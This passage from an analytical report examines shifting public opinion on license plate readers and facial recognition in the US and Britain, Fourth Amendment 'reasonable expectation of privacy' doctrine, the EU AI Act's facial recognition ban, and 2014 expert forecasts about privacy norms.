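If the two surveys are comparable, support fell by at least 12 points. Even if everyone who died that year had been a supporter and everyone who turned 18 was an opponent, cohort replacement could have lowered support by only about three points. Most of the fall must have come from people changing their minds, a period effect.

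Immigration enforcement was one of the first reasons cities dropped Flock's license plate readers. Some did so as the Trump administration's crackdown escalated in the winter, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). Some police had used the data for immigration enforcement without the consent of the local government that ran the cameras. In September 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 8,832 adults whether their local government should share plate data with federal agencies for immigration enforcement. If the published answers follow YouGov's usual order, about 40% were in favor and 45% opposed. A companion question, about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) using the data to track undocumented immigrants, split people evenly. Many people who supported the cameras in 2025 must therefore have opposed this use of them.

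More abuses were reported over the summer. A Texas sheriff's office had used the network to track a woman who may have had an abortion, and journalists documented police officers using it to follow wives and former partners. An officer in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, had searched for a former partner more than 40 times, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). In December 2025, a YouTuber had found at least 70 Flock cameras that anyone on the internet could access without a password, according to Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*. Many were a model that follows people instead of cars, and some showed children in parks.

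These stories drew attention to the cameras, but most people's main objection was broader. In September, Navigator Research asked registered voters to pick their top three concerns from a list of eight (*What the Flock?*, 2026). A third chose the collection of information about people not suspected of a crime, a third chose the lack of consent, and 32% chose the government's ability to track where people go every day. Fewer chose stalking by people with access to the data (24% of women and 23% of men). Some of the top concerns would remain even if no officer ever misused the system.

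### Young and old

In September 2026 the National Policing Institute, a research organization that works with police, released *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, a survey of 1,435 American adults. It found that 54.4% opposed police use of the readers in their community and 34.6% supported it. Opposition was 67.6% among people aged 25 to 34 and 40.6% among those 65 and over, the only age group in which supporters outnumbered opponents. Opinion differed more by age than by race, ethnicity or sex.

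Navigator Research found a much smaller gap. In its poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57% of people aged 18 to 34 opposed police use of Flock cameras, compared with 50% of those 55 and over. Navigator compared broader age groups, which tends to shrink differences, and with a few hundred people in each group, the seven-point gap could be due to chance. But answers to its other questions showed the same pattern, with about 69% of Generation Z concerned about the cameras, compared with 56% of baby boomers. There is good evidence that young adults are more opposed, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

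The institute used an opt-in sample, so some young respondents may have answered carelessly. As in YouGov's 2026 survey, though, carelessness probably did not create the gap, since neither saying yes to everything nor clicking at random could raise opposition from a minority to 67.6%.

YouGov found the same pattern in 2026 for government monitoring of suspects and protesters, and it could still be either an age effect or a cohort effect. Flock was founded in 2017, so people now aged 25 to 34 did not grow up with its cameras, and neither did their elders. This rules out the explanation that the younger group was rejecting something older people had known all their lives.

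### How purpose and safeguards change the answer

Public acceptance of the readers depended mostly on how police would use them. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 88.3% accepted using the cameras to find missing or abducted children, and more than 80% accepted using them to investigate violent crimes or recover stolen vehicles. Only 17.7% accepted using them to monitor protests. A camera that could help find a child would also record protesters' cars, so the limits people want are on how police search the records.

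The institute also asked what police should do with readers they already had. About 44.8% wanted to keep them with new restrictions, 15.6% wanted to keep them as they were, and a third wanted to end the programs, according to Police1's *Survey*. Police1, a news site for police officers, led with the finding that six in ten favored keeping the programs. An opponent of the cameras could use the same answers to report that nearly eight in ten wanted to restrict or end the programs.

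The majority that opposed the readers overlaps with the majority that favored keeping them. Only 39.6% of respondents did not choose one of the two "keep" options, so at least 14.8% must have opposed the readers and still favored keeping them. That is more than a quarter of the opponents. Some of them may have disliked the cameras but thought strict rules would be enough. Others may have been drawn to the middle option, as people often are. The difference between opposition to the readers and support for removing them also resembles Pew's 2013 finding that people are more willing to support surveillance that already exists than surveillance a government might start.

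Arguments had little effect. When the institute showed people accurate but one-sided statements about the cameras, their preferred policy shifted by 4.4 points in one direction or 3.0 in the other. Safeguards seemed to matter more. Independent audits were the most popular, with 41.8% saying audits would raise their confidence the most, and 57.5% said their support would increase if their police adopted the safeguards they had picked. But people were predicting their own reactions right after choosing the safeguards, and nobody has yet tested whether their support would rise.

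Trust in the local police only partly reduced opposition to the readers. Among respondents who rated their department in the top third for fairness and respect, 31.6% still opposed them. Some of their concern was probably about other agencies, since very liberal and conservative respondents differed by 71.6 points in their concern about ICE getting the data, more than on any other measure in the survey.

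About 11.6% of respondents said that worry about the cameras had influenced their route, or whether they made a trip at all, in the previous year. That would be a large chilling effect, involving about 30 million adults. As with Cato's question about home cameras, though, careless answers can easily inflate a figure this small.

### Why some polls find more support

Polls paid for by companies that sell security cameras found much more support. Hanwha Vision reported that 77.9% of Americans supported license plate readers, according to 98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry?* LiveView Technologies paid for a Harris Poll of 2,089 adults and reported that the public mainly opposes "unchecked, indiscriminate surveillance", according to KSL's *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring*. The company's own summary, *Survey Shows Strong Support for Security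 Cameras and ALPR in Public Spaces* (Boucher, 2026), adds that people expected visible signs and clear limits on how long anyone keeps the data. PubliCola's *As Business-Backed Poll Says Most Support Police Surveillance Cameras* (2026) covered a similar result in Seattle, along with privacy advocates' criticisms.

Who paid for the polls can't be the whole explanation, because CivicScience, a market research company that doesn't sell cameras, also found more support than opposition in August. At the other extreme, a Marquette poll in Wisconsin told registered voters that Flock's 120,000 cameras let the company and police track vehicles, then asked whether the cameras were an unacceptable violation of privacy or an important police tool. About 63% called them a violation, according to Styf (2026), in *Poll*.

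| Poll in 2026 | Who answered | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanwha Vision | 1,000 adults | 78 | – |
| CivicScience, August | Adults | 43 | 36 |
| YouGov, August | 20,000 people | 38 | 46 |
| National Policing Institute, September | 1,435 adults | 35 | 54 |
| Navigator Research, September | 1,000 registered voters | 30 | 53 |
| Marquette | Registered voters in Wisconsin | 37 | 63 |

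Navigator's two figures are calculated from its report that opponents led by 23 points and 17% were unsure. Navigator is a progressive project, so a preference for one result could have affected its wording as much as it could have affected Hanwha's.

Much of the spread probably comes from people who would accept the cameras under strict rules. Nearly half of Hanwha's supporters fell into this group, which leaves about 40% of all respondents who supported the readers without that condition, close to YouGov's 38%. These conditional supporters count as supporters when a question mentions rules, but many count as opponents when it offers only the cameras as they are now. A city council therefore can't learn much from a vendor's 78% or an activist's 63% about what residents would think of a particular contract.

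### From opinion to decisions

Canceled contracts were the first sign that opinion was affecting policy. Austin ended its contract in June 2025, and Denver cut off Flock in February 2026. In August the council of Lago Vista, Texas, a town near Austin that had favored Trump by 20 points in 2024, voted unanimously to end its own contract. By then at least 100 cities had switched off readers or canceled contracts with Flock or similar companies, according to DeFlock.

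These cities are a small share of the network. Flock said in September that its cameras were running in 6,000 communities, so even if all 100 cities had been its customers, fewer than 2% would have left. Some also kept using plate readers. Denver hired another company, Axon, to run its readers, with new rules on how long to keep data and when to share it with federal authorities.

Lawmakers in at least 16 states also introduced bills to regulate the readers in 2026, but only three states passed them. After Washington's governor signed one of these laws, Spokane County switched off nearly 100 cameras in April, and several other local governments in the state followed. In early September Florida's Republican administration ordered readers removed from land beside state highways, according to *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (Rankin, 2026). The order left cameras on city streets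 in place. Rhode Island's Democratic governor, Dan McKee, paused new installations a few weeks before a contested primary, and an opponent questioned the timing.

The issue was new to many politicians. In April Tom Tiffany, a Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, said he didn't know what Flock cameras were, but by September he was promising to pause state funding for them. His Democratic opponent, David Crowley, boasted of limiting them in Milwaukee County, and Republicans answered that Crowley had long supported police surveillance. In Pennsylvania both candidates for governor said they would support a ban. Ardary (2026) reports in *Texas voters split on top races, oppose data centers and Flock-style cameras* that Texans were evenly divided over the US Senate race but opposed the cameras.

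In Congress, the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed safeguards, while Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley proposed a ban. Trump said he liked the cameras, according to TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*. His support could eventually divide the parties. Navigator found that "MAGA Republicans" were the only partisan group with more supporters than opponents, by 46% to 40%, but majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents were concerned about the cameras.

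On November 3, voters in a couple of communities rejected license plate readers at the ballot box, according to Lipton's EFF article *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* (2026). Reason's *Midterms 2026* (2026) also listed the rejection of the readers among the day's notable results. Data centers, the other technology voters had turned against, were on far more ballots, and voters favored limiting them in 40 of 41 local contests, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

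Flock made concessions on August 13, cutting the default time for storing plate records from 30 days to seven, making software that detects misuse mandatory, and letting cities restrict other departments' searches to certain crimes. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, also said police should need an active case number to search. He had called DeFlock's campaigners "terrorists" and later apologized. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) called the shorter storage period the most important change, because police might have to pay to keep records longer. But a city can choose a longer period, and EFF wants police to get a judge's warrant before searching past records.

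The polls by the National Policing Institute and Navigator, published in September after the concessions, both found majorities opposed. This suggests that safeguards may win back less support than people predict. The evidence is weak, because many of those polled had probably not heard of the changes, which did not include independent audits, the safeguard respondents favored most.

### Britain's street cameras

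Britain got used to police and council cameras earlier than America did. A few towns installed them in the 1980s. In February 1993 a shopping center's camera recorded two boys leading away two-year-old James Bulger, whom they then murdered, and television showed the pictures for weeks. From 1994 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had towns compete for camera funding, and it paid for hundreds of systems over the next decade.

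In 2005 the criminologists Martin Gill and Angela Spriggs published an evaluation of 13 CCTV systems for the Home Office. Crime fell significantly in only two of the areas, compared with similar areas nearby. The researchers also surveyed residents of the same places before and after the cameras went up, which makes the study useful evidence on habituation. Support slipped in most areas, though it stayed above 70% in all but one. Living with cameras therefore doesn't seem to have made people like them more, and later acceptance probably owes more to people's original reasons for wanting the cameras than to getting used to them.

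British police also run a national network of license plate readers, which collects tens of millions of records a day. It can keep them for up to a year, compared with Flock's new default of a week, yet it has caused much less controversy than Flock. The technology alone therefore can't explain why Americans turned against the readers.

### Live facial recognition

In live facial recognition, a camera films people walking past and software converts each face into a set of numbers. The software compares these numbers with those of people on a watchlist, such as suspects wanted by the courts. If a face is similar enough to one on the list, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. Police say they immediately delete the data of people who don't match. Officers can also use facial recognition retrospectively by comparing a picture from a doorbell or shop camera with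 millions of police photographs.

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017, and London's Metropolitan Police made it a regular tactic in 2020. In the year to September 2025, the London force scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests. It counted ten false alerts, at most about 1% of all alerts, which is far below the 71% that the Californian department found for license plates. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black.

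Polls suggest that most people in Britain approve of police using facial recognition. In a 2025 survey for London's mayor, 85% of Londoners supported using live facial recognition to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk of harming others. The question named the most popular uses, much like asking Americans about missing children. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organizations, surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024, and around nine in ten saw benefits in police use of facial recognition. But 39% of all respondents and 57% of Black respondents were also concerned about it. In the same survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI in general. The support of many British people therefore seems conditional, like that of the Americans who would keep plate readers under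 new rules.

Young people in Britain may also be warier than their elders. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor, more than half of Londoners thought police use of live facial recognition was acceptable. But 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police were using it, about twice the share among all respondents. The survey was done before police used the technology routinely, and people don't always do what they say they would. Even so, its results don't suggest that growing up with street cameras has made young Londoners more accepting of facial recognition.

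### Britons who objected

British acceptance has limits. By 2010, police in Birmingham had put up about 200 cameras, most of them license plate readers, around two largely Muslim neighborhoods. The police and council had said the project was meant to fight ordinary crime, but the money came from a counterterrorism fund. After residents found out and protested that year, officials covered the cameras with plastic bags, and the police took them down in 2011.

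In 2019 newspapers revealed that the owners of a large development at King's Cross in London had been using facial recognition on passersby, and the owners stopped within weeks. In 2023 opponents of a London charge on older, more polluting vehicles stole or damaged hundreds of the license plate cameras that enforced it. The vandals were angry mainly about the charge.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its rules and resumed using it. In December 2025 the government published tests of software that police use to search their stored photographs. At one setting it produced a false match for 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

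That month the Home Office also opened a consultation on a law specifically for facial recognition and similar technologies, including when police should be able to use them and whether a new regulator should oversee them. Until then police had relied on their general powers, along with data protection, human rights and equality law. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, the government said it would increase the number of facial recognition vans from ten to 50. The planned law was both a response to critics and a way to let police use the technology more widely.

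### What lets opinion act as a check

The British and American polls covered different technologies, so they can't show that Americans are less tolerant overall. But in 2019, Kostka and colleagues found that Britons supported the government's right to film people in public more firmly than Americans did, so some of the contrast predates the fight over Flock. Still, a majority of Americans supported license plate readers as recently as 2025, and what happened next depended on conditions that are mostly weaker in Britain.

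One is that people could see what they were objecting to. Flock cameras stand on poles by the street. Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, blocks the view of one a few times a week with a sign taped to a roof rake. Volunteers can map the cameras, and vandals had damaged them in at least 36 states by August. Americans could not see the NSA collecting their phone records, and learned of it only from newspapers and leaked documents. British police put up signs when they use live facial recognition, but the camera van usually leaves after a few hours, and nobody on the street can see police search recorded images later.

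Americans could also take their objections to a local buyer. A city council signs the contract, has to renew it, and may change its mind after one well-attended meeting. Some cities also have boards that review such purchases in advance. In March 2026 the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) warned that a combined Flock system could identify a car, call up nearby footage and send a drone to follow the car. The board said it knew of no assessment of these abilities together. By contrast, England and Wales have 43 regional police forces, the central government pays for many of the facial recognition vans, and British towns don't hold binding votes on police equipment. Birmingham's residents succeeded partly because their cameras, like Flock's, were fixed in particular streets and had a local sponsor.

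Local control is weaker when police departments share data. Residents of a town that cancels its contract still drive past cameras in the next town, and any department with access can search those records. This is one reason campaigners moved on to state governments and Congress.

Abuse of license plate readers gave Americans a reason to act against them. The readers had been spreading for years, and anyone could have worked out that they recorded innocent drivers, but opinion turned when the public learned of particular victims, such as the woman whom a Texas sheriff's office tracked. Facial recognition in Britain has had false matches and a court defeat, but no similar run of stories about officers stalking their former partners.

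Anger of this kind can fade. Opinion on monitoring phones and e-mail swung away and back within five years of September 11, and by 2028 Americans may feel differently about Flock too. But the anger can still have a lasting effect if officials act before it fades, because a city that has canceled its contract or a state that has passed a law would have to decide again before the cameras came back.

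Elections pressed politicians to act, even where voters had no choice on the issue. In Pennsylvania, both candidates for governor favored a ban because they had judged that opposition was popular. But elections are a less reliable check for the people most opposed. In the National Policing Institute's survey, supporters outnumbered opponents only among people 65 and over, and older Americans vote at much higher rates than young adults, especially in local contests. The communities that rejected the readers in November therefore probably had electorates friendlier to the cameras than their adult populations as a whole.

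## The reasonable expectation of privacy in American law

A constitutional limit on surveillance is harder to undo than a city council's decision to cancel its license plate readers, which the council can reverse after the next election. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", so police usually need a judge's warrant before they search for evidence of a crime. If a form of surveillance is not a "search", the amendment does not apply, and police need neither a warrant nor suspicion. Courts decide what counts as a search partly by asking how much privacy society expects, so a change in norms could weaken this limit too.

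### The Katz test

For decades the Supreme Court tied searches to physical intrusion. In 1928 it held that federal agents had not searched a bootlegger when they tapped his phone lines without entering his property. It abandoned that approach in Katz v. United States (1967). FBI agents had attached a recording device to the outside of a public phone booth in Los Angeles and caught Charles Katz placing illegal bets. The Court ruled that this was a search, although the device never entered the booth. Justice John Marshall Harlan proposed a two-part test in a separate opinion, and the Court later adopted it:

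1. The person showed an actual expectation of privacy.
2. Society is prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable.

Katz met the first condition by shutting the door of the booth. He met the second because people generally assumed that nobody could listen in on a call from a closed booth.

Police also carry out a search when they physically intrude on someone's property to get information, as officers did in United States v. Jones (2012) by attaching a GPS tracker to a car. *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025) argues that this second test depends on physical intrusion, not trespass law, and that lower courts are unsure what it means. The test protects drivers from attached trackers however much privacy they expect, but it offers little protection from a camera on a pole, which records without physical intrusion.

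### The circularity problem

Suppose a city installs facial recognition cameras on every corner, and 20 years later hardly anyone expects to walk downtown anonymously. If a defendant argues that police needed a warrant to trace her movements, the prosecutor can reply that no reasonable person still expects privacy there. The cameras would have lowered the expectations that limit surveillance, which would permit more of it.

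Court rulings themselves shape what people expect. Richard Posner, then a law professor, pointed out in 1979 that whether someone expects privacy "will depend on what the legal rule is". The Supreme Court had tried to avoid this circularity a year earlier in Rakas v. Illinois by saying that expectations must have a source outside the Fourth Amendment, such as property law or shared social understandings. Relying on social understandings helps only if court rulings do not shape them.

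The Court addressed the problem again in Smith v. Maryland (1979). It imagined the government announcing on national television that officers could from then on enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court said that such "conditioned" expectations could not decide what the amendment protects. Judges would instead have to make a "normative inquiry" into how much privacy people ought to have.

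This safeguard is narrower than it looks, because the Court's example is a sudden, deliberate act by the government. If expectations of privacy fall gradually because millions of homeowners buy doorbell cameras, it is less clear that anyone has conditioned the public.

Smith also lost his case. Police had asked the phone company to record the numbers he dialed, and the Court held that this was not a search because callers knowingly give those numbers to the company. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine. In 2013 the secret court that oversees the NSA relied on it to approve the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

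Some rulings also make protection depend on how common a technology is. In California v. Ciraolo (1986), the Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to look for marijuana in a fenced yard from a plane, partly because flights overhead were routine. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), it held that aiming a heat-sensing camera at a house was a search, but limited that rule to devices "not in general public use". If such cameras became a standard phone accessory, police could argue that the rule no longer applied. Commercial products could therefore weaken protection against state monitoring even if public opinion of the state stayed the same.

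### Before and after a ruling on phones

Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, tested whether a court ruling changes how much privacy people expect. They chose Riley v. California, in which the Supreme Court unanimously decided on June 25, 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The decision surprised many lawyers and was the lead story on the evening news of two of the three main television networks.

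The researchers surveyed a new sample of 700 to 1,399 Americans about two weeks before the ruling and again one week, one year and two years after it. They drew the samples from the opt-in panel of Toluna, the firm that had polled Americans about Google Glass. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished in less than a third of the typical time, which should have removed some careless answers.

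Respondents imagined police arresting someone for cocaine possession or attempted murder. They considered a list of phone searches, such as reading text messages, and a list of physical searches, such as opening a backpack. For each one they said whether the arrested person would reasonably expect police to do it, and whether the Constitution allowed it without a warrant. Separate questions asked whether other police methods would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy. Higher scores in the table mean that people expected more privacy:

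| Average answer | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy expected in an arrested person's phone (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Share of phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Share of physical searches thought to need a warrant | 48% | 50% | 47% | 48% |
| Facial recognition at a stadium violates expectations (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.47 |
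| Turning on a suspect's webcam violates expectations (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.02 | 3.87 | 3.75 |

Expectations about phones rose slightly in the week after the ruling but had returned to their earlier level a year later. The rise came entirely from the 40% of respondents who said they had heard of the decision. They thought 77% of the phone searches needed a warrant, while everyone else thought 68% did. A year later, only 21% said they had heard of it, and their expectations were no higher than other people's.

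At the end of the survey, the researchers told everyone what the Court had decided and asked the phone questions again. Among people who had not known about the ruling, the share of searches thought to need a warrant rose from 67% to 84%. This is weak evidence that people's expectations follow the law closely, because respondents were probably repeating what they had just read. Outside a survey, most people never hear of a ruling or soon forget it.

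Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that circularity is largely a myth and that judges can safely use opinion surveys to decide what privacy society expects. Their evidence includes an older study in which people still considered police use of informants and bank records highly intrusive, many years after courts approved both. They had made a similar argument as the main drafters of a brief that presented survey evidence to the justices.

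The main gap in their evidence is that Riley expanded privacy, while the circularity argument is mostly about losing it. The researchers acknowledge that people might react differently to a ruling that reduced their rights.

Some expectations also fell during the study. By 2016, people were less likely to say that stadium facial recognition or remote webcam activation violated expectations of privacy, and the score for obtaining suspects' e-mails from their internet provider had also dropped. Riley can't explain these changes, which went in the opposite direction from the ruling and did not appear in the week after it, and they were too fast to result from cohort replacement. Something other than the courts had lowered people's expectations. The November 2015 attacks in Paris may have affected answers to the stadium question, which mentioned known terrorists.

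### Young and old after Riley

Older respondents expected slightly more privacy in an arrested person's phone. Scores on the five-point scale rose by 0.006 points with each year of age, so a 65-year-old scored about 0.24 points higher than a 25-year-old, a difference about as large as the brief rise after Riley. But age made no difference to whether people thought the Constitution required a warrant, so young people's slightly lower expectation of privacy is closer to resignation than to tolerance of police searches.

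A two-year study can reveal little about generational change. If this age gap were a cohort effect, younger people replacing older ones would lower the national average by at most about 0.006 points a year, or 0.012 over the whole study. Two of the surveys can differ by about 0.12 points by chance alone, so a change at this rate would take about 20 years to become visible.

Kugler and Strahilevitz concede that circularity might operate over a generation, but reply that expectations have to come from somewhere and that the public deserves credit if its expectations adapt to changing realities. They add that it may be impossible to disprove claims that effects appear only after a decade or two, because so much else changes in the meantime.

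Their first reply answers the complaint that the law's reasoning is circular, but not the concern that people will lose protection. If Americans in 2050 expect no anonymity in public and judges follow them, the reasoning may be coherent, but the limit on police will still be weaker. In *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity*, Donelson (2021) defines the worry more broadly, as courts withholding protection because of expectations that have been improperly reduced. He suggests dropping the first part of the Katz test, which would help a defendant who had personally given up on privacy. But the second part would still refer to society's expectations, so a change in those could still matter.

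### Small intrusions that the law ignores

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) argue in *Privacy Nicks* that the law itself helps people get used to surveillance. Legal rules rely on social norms to determine when an intrusion is serious enough to count, and they do not cover small, frequent intrusions, or "privacy nicks". For example, each doorbell camera that films the sidewalk does little harm on its own. By the time cameras cover the whole street, residents may be so used to them that the norm against full coverage no longer exists.

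The Riley study doesn't refute this argument, because it tested whether one famous ruling changed expectations within two years, while Hartzog and colleagues are concerned with thousands of intrusions that no court ever stops. Kugler and Strahilevitz also doubt that people can get used to police practices they never see, but people see doorbell cameras and smart glasses every day.

But the argument about nicks doesn't show how fast the mechanism works, or whether it works at all. It would predict the fall in expectations about facial recognition between 2014 and 2016, but not young Americans' wariness toward government monitoring or the public's turn against license plate readers after years of their quiet expansion. Among the Finnish volunteers who lived with cameras at home, concern leveled off largely because they hid from the sensors.

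*Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* criticizes courts that decline to rule on a new surveillance practice until the norms about it become clear. The technology keeps spreading while they wait, so they give up their power over how the norms form. The article also criticizes treating a norm as permanently settled, which can preserve old prejudices about race, gender or class.

### Phone location records

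In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court considered whether police needed a warrant to obtain a phone's location records. Phone companies log which cell tower a phone connects to, and investigators of a series of store robberies had obtained Timothy Carpenter's logs without a warrant. The logs showed his approximate location an average of 101 times a day. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days of such records was a search.

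The government argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Carpenter's phone company already had his location data. The majority replied that people do not voluntarily share their location in any meaningful sense, because they can hardly live without a phone and every phone creates these records.

The Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a crime scene instead of tracking a known suspect. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police had Google search its Location History data, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes to within around 20 meters. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the building. Police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google provided the names of those three, including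 Okello Chatrie.

On June 29, 2026, the Court held six to three that police had conducted a search, even though they obtained only about two hours of data. It left the warrant's validity to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which could still allow the evidence because officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. Google has since moved Location History onto users' own phones and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

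The majority also rejected the idea that a search begins only once an intrusion "goes too far". It compared briefly looking at location data to barely opening a front door and seeing only a rug, which is still a search when an officer does it. For phone location, at least, this closes the gap that worries Hartzog and colleagues, since even a small intrusion now counts as a search.

### Which expectations the justices use

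The majority in Chatrie cited Pew's figures on smartphone ownership, which rose from 56% of Americans in 2013 to 91% in 2025, but no survey of how much privacy people expect. In Carpenter, the Court had relied on what police could do before the digital age, when following someone for weeks was too expensive to do often. Comparing new surveillance with a fixed point in the past keeps the baseline from shifting with each generation's expectations.

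Widespread use of phones also strengthened the case for privacy, contrary to the circularity argument. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his data, because only about a third of Google account holders had turned Location History on. Its lawyer said the case would be "much closer" if 80% had. The Supreme Court's majority asked what would happen if nearly everyone in "an age cohort" used a feature and few other people did. Under the government's approach, a 20-year-old's data might have constitutional protection when a 60-year-old's did not. The Court took such questions as a sign that the approach was wrong, so protection for phone location does not depend on a generation's habits.

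Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, pointed out that bank cards are also close to indispensable and reveal just as much, yet police still need no warrant for bank records. He also warned of upheaval in Fourth Amendment law, but Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* considers that warning overblown and describes the decision as a modest extension of *Carpenter*. The majority repeatedly referred to the ordinary things people do on their phones, so it is unclear whether the ruling protects data from a smart speaker or doorbell.

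Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that police had searched Chatrie's data but would abandon the Katz test. He wrote that nobody knows whether the test concerns the privacy people do expect or the privacy they should expect, and that judges are the wrong people to decide either question. He would ask instead whether the data belonged to Chatrie, who could edit, export and delete it. Protection under this test would not weaken as norms changed, but the test would do little for people recorded by others' cameras, since a driver, for example, does not own a police photograph of a license plate.

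### Rulings on license plate readers

License plate readers fall between two lines of cases. In United States v. Knotts (1983), the Supreme Court held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads, where anyone can see them. But in Jones, five justices thought that tracking a car's every movement for a long time does intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lower courts have therefore asked whether a network of readers records enough to resemble such tracking.

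Massachusetts's highest court took this approach in Commonwealth v. McCarthy (2020). Police had used cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod to follow a suspected drug dealer's trips. The court said that using records from enough cameras in enough places would be a search, but that four cameras on two bridges were too few.

In Norfolk, Virginia, two residents sued over a network of about 176 Flock cameras. The cameras had photographed plaintiff Lee Schmidt's car 526 times in about four and a half months, or roughly four times a day. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city because the network could not track the whole of a person's movements, but recognized that a more extensive network might.

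Under this approach, each new camera is lawful until the network as a whole becomes too revealing, the pattern Hartzog and colleagues criticize. By the time a network is dense enough to require a warrant, a city may have relied on it for years.

Chatrie leaves open how the Fourth Amendment applies to license plate reader records. The majority rejected time limits for phone data and objected to letting officials pick what they want from an all-encompassing database, which is also what they do when they search plate records. But it distinguished Knotts partly because the surveillance in that case was confined to public roads, as plate readers usually are.

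Surveys might not help drivers much either. The news stories that turned Americans against license plate readers also taught them that the devices were recording their trips. A judge who took "expectation" to mean a prediction would find that drivers now expect less privacy, even though more of them want it.

### The European Union's rule

The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of real-time facial recognition without asking what people expect. Article 5 bans remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement when it happens in real time, like the live facial recognition that London's police use under their general powers. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. It allows exceptions where the use is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

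- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, a country must first pass a law permitting the practice, and it may set stricter rules or allow no exceptions. Police need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they may start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if approval is refused they must stop and delete the data.

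A European judge therefore does not need to know whether people have become used to facial recognition. Even if every young person in Lisbon thought it normal for police to scan a crowd for shoplifters, the practice would still be illegal.

The rule does not cover searches of recorded footage. Separate provisions generally give police up to 48 hours to request authorization for these searches when they are looking for a known suspect. Those provisions are part of the act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply in August 2026, but European lawmakers have moved to postpone them until December 2027. The act also does not cover national security.

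Public opinion still matters when politicians write or change such a rule. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban without exceptions, but national governments insisted on exceptions. The European Commission must review the list of banned practices every year, so greater public tolerance could eventually lead to a weaker ban. But politicians would have to propose and vote for that change openly, whereas an American court could reach a similar result by finding that expectations had changed.

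A fixed rule also needs someone to enforce it. In March 2025 Hungary banned events such as Budapest's Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, although attending was a minor offense. Critics said this violated the AI Act, but whether the system worked in real time was disputed. More than 100,000 people marched that June anyway, and the police later said they would not fine them.

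## Forecasts of public tolerance

A judge who lets privacy protection depend on public expectations relies on a forecast of how those expectations will change. Most such forecasts set no date, so nobody can check them. But Pew Research Center's *The Future of Privacy* (2014) collected predictions for 2025 from more than 2,500 people.

### What experts predicted in 2014

Pew and Elon University asked technologists, academics, lawyers and others who followed the internet closely whether policymakers and technology companies would create a "secure, popularly accepted, and trusted privacy-rights infrastructure" by 2025. This infrastructure would have to leave room for business while giving people easy ways to protect their personal information. Of the 2,511 people who responded, about 55% said no and 45% said yes. Respondents also described how they thought public norms about privacy would have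 changed by 2025.

The split is weak evidence of the norms respondents expected, because people gave the same answer for opposite reasons. Some who said yes thought that new tools, or a backlash against the worst invasions of privacy, would give people more control. Others thought people would get so used to sharing their data that few would object. One person who said no thought the public would be content anyway, because only cranks would still care about privacy.

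Jonathan Grudin, a researcher at Microsoft, made the generational argument most clearly. He argued that older people's habits assumed a degree of privacy that young people had never experienced and would not miss. He expected this shifting baseline to reduce concern about privacy by 2025 through cohort replacement, as people who had grown up with cameras everywhere became a larger share of the population.

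Tom Standage, an editor at The Economist, doubted that young people's views on privacy were so different. He took the success of Snapchat, an app whose messages disappear, as a sign that they wanted to keep some things private. He also thought people worry more about privacy as they get older. Such an age effect would leave the national average about the same.

Several respondents expected people's wishes and their behavior to diverge. Joe Kochan, an executive at the technology organization US Ignite, predicted that people would want more privacy while giving up more control over their data. The researcher danah boyd thought people would be far more aware of how others used and abused their data but have just as little power over it.

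### Privacy law in 2025 and 2026

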